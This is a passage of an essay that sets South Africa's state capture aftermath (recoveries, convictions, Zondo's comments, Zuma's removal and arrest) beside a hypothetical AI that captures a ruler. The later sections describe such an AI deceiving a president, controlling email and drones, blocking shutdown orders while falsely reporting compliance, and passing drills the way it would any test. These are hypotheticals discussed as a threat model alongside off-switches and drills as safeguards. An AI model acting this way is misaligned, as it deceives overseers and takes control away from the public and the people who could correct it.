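By November 2026 the government had recovered R17.2 billion, roughly a billion dollars, according to SAnews' *Government recovers R17.2 billion linked to state capture* (2026). That is about 30 percent of the roughly R57 billion in state spending that the commission estimated was tainted by capture, although the state did get something for part of that spending. SAnews' *SIU, AFU successes underscore government's anti-corruption stance* (2026) reports that the prosecutors' forfeiture unit had recovered R8.3 billion by September, but victims had received R3.68 billion of it.

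Six criminal cases had ended by November, all in convictions, and fifteen were still before the courts. In one of the more recent cases, a court convicted two directors and several Gupta-linked companies of fraud and money laundering involving R107.5 million (Nemakonde, 2026, *Two directors, Gupta-linked companies convicted of R107.5m fraud, money laundering*). In 2023, a court in the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of the Gupta brothers.

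The government had completed or nearly completed 34 of the 60 reforms it promised. *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report* (Grange, 2026) notes that the independent agency meant to prevent corruption in state purchasing did not yet exist in August 2026. The Constitutional Court has struck down a purchasing law that four of the reforms depended on.

Zondo doubts that parliament would do better next time. In Engineering News' *Should state capture reoccur, the ANC would be unlikely to prevent it*, he explains that a majority party does not expect its members to vote against a president from their own party. Parliament had hundreds of members, but most voted on this question as their party told them to. The Public Protector and the judges acted sooner because they did not need the party's permission.

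The Guptas were also easier to expose than an AI might be. They offered a job to Mcebisi Jonas, who refused it and told the country, and their companies left emails and bank records. An AI that captured a president by deception would not need to make anyone an offer, so there might be no one to refuse it and speak out. If the AI also ran the government's email, there might be no leak either.

### One quick ruler or many slow institutions

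A ruler who discovers that an AI has deceived him can order a shutdown within the hour, without persuading a committee, winning a court case or waiting for a party conference. But if he never realises that the AI has captured him, or no longer cares, nobody has the legal power to remove him. Madison wanted impeachment for this reason. South Africa's institutions needed years to remove Zuma, but they could do it even though he did not want to go.

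Whether the chance of noticing a capture matters more than the speed of the response depends on how long the AI needs to make its position permanent. Suppose a ruler has a 60 percent chance of noticing the capture within a day and otherwise never notices, while a divided government always notices but takes two years to act. If the AI needs one month to make its control of the drones permanent, the ruler stops it 60 percent of the time and the divided government never does. If the AI needs five years, the divided government always stops it, and the ruler's chance is still 60 percent.

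Those numbers are invented, and divided governments are not always slow. Zuma replaced van Rooyen after four days because anyone could see the currency falling. A quiet change in who manages the drones would be harder to notice. Letting any one official switch a system off, at least while the others investigate, would partly compensate for this.

People around a captured ruler can still overthrow him illegally. An officer who realised that an AI was giving the orders might lead his troops to the palace. But De Bruin found that the rival forces that defend a ruler against coups make them more likely to fail. Those forces protect a ruler in his right mind, but they would also make it harder for a country to remove one under an AI's control. If machines have replaced the officers, there may be no one left to attempt a coup.

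### When the enforcers ignore the order

Both kinds of correction end with an order that somebody has to carry out. In June 2021 South Africa's Constitutional Court sentenced Zuma to fifteen months in prison for refusing to testify to the commission, and told the police to arrest him if he did not surrender. He gave himself up shortly before the deadline. The judges had no force of their own, but he had reason to believe the police would obey them.

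If the AI controls the command system for automated enforcers such as drones, a ruler's shutdown order may never reach them, and the AI could falsely report that it had. The ruler's ability to act quickly would then not help. A parliament that removed a captured president would have a similar problem if the drones still accepted only the old president's credentials. When Ramaphosa replaced Zuma, soldiers and police officers knew from the news who their new president was, but someone would have to update the drones to recognize a new president, using software that the AI might already control.

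A remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI would restore both advantages if it worked. Either kind of government could hold regular drills, ordering the drones to shut down and sending people to check that they had. A drill would reveal a broken switch or a careless design, but a deceptively misaligned AI might pass it as it would any other test.
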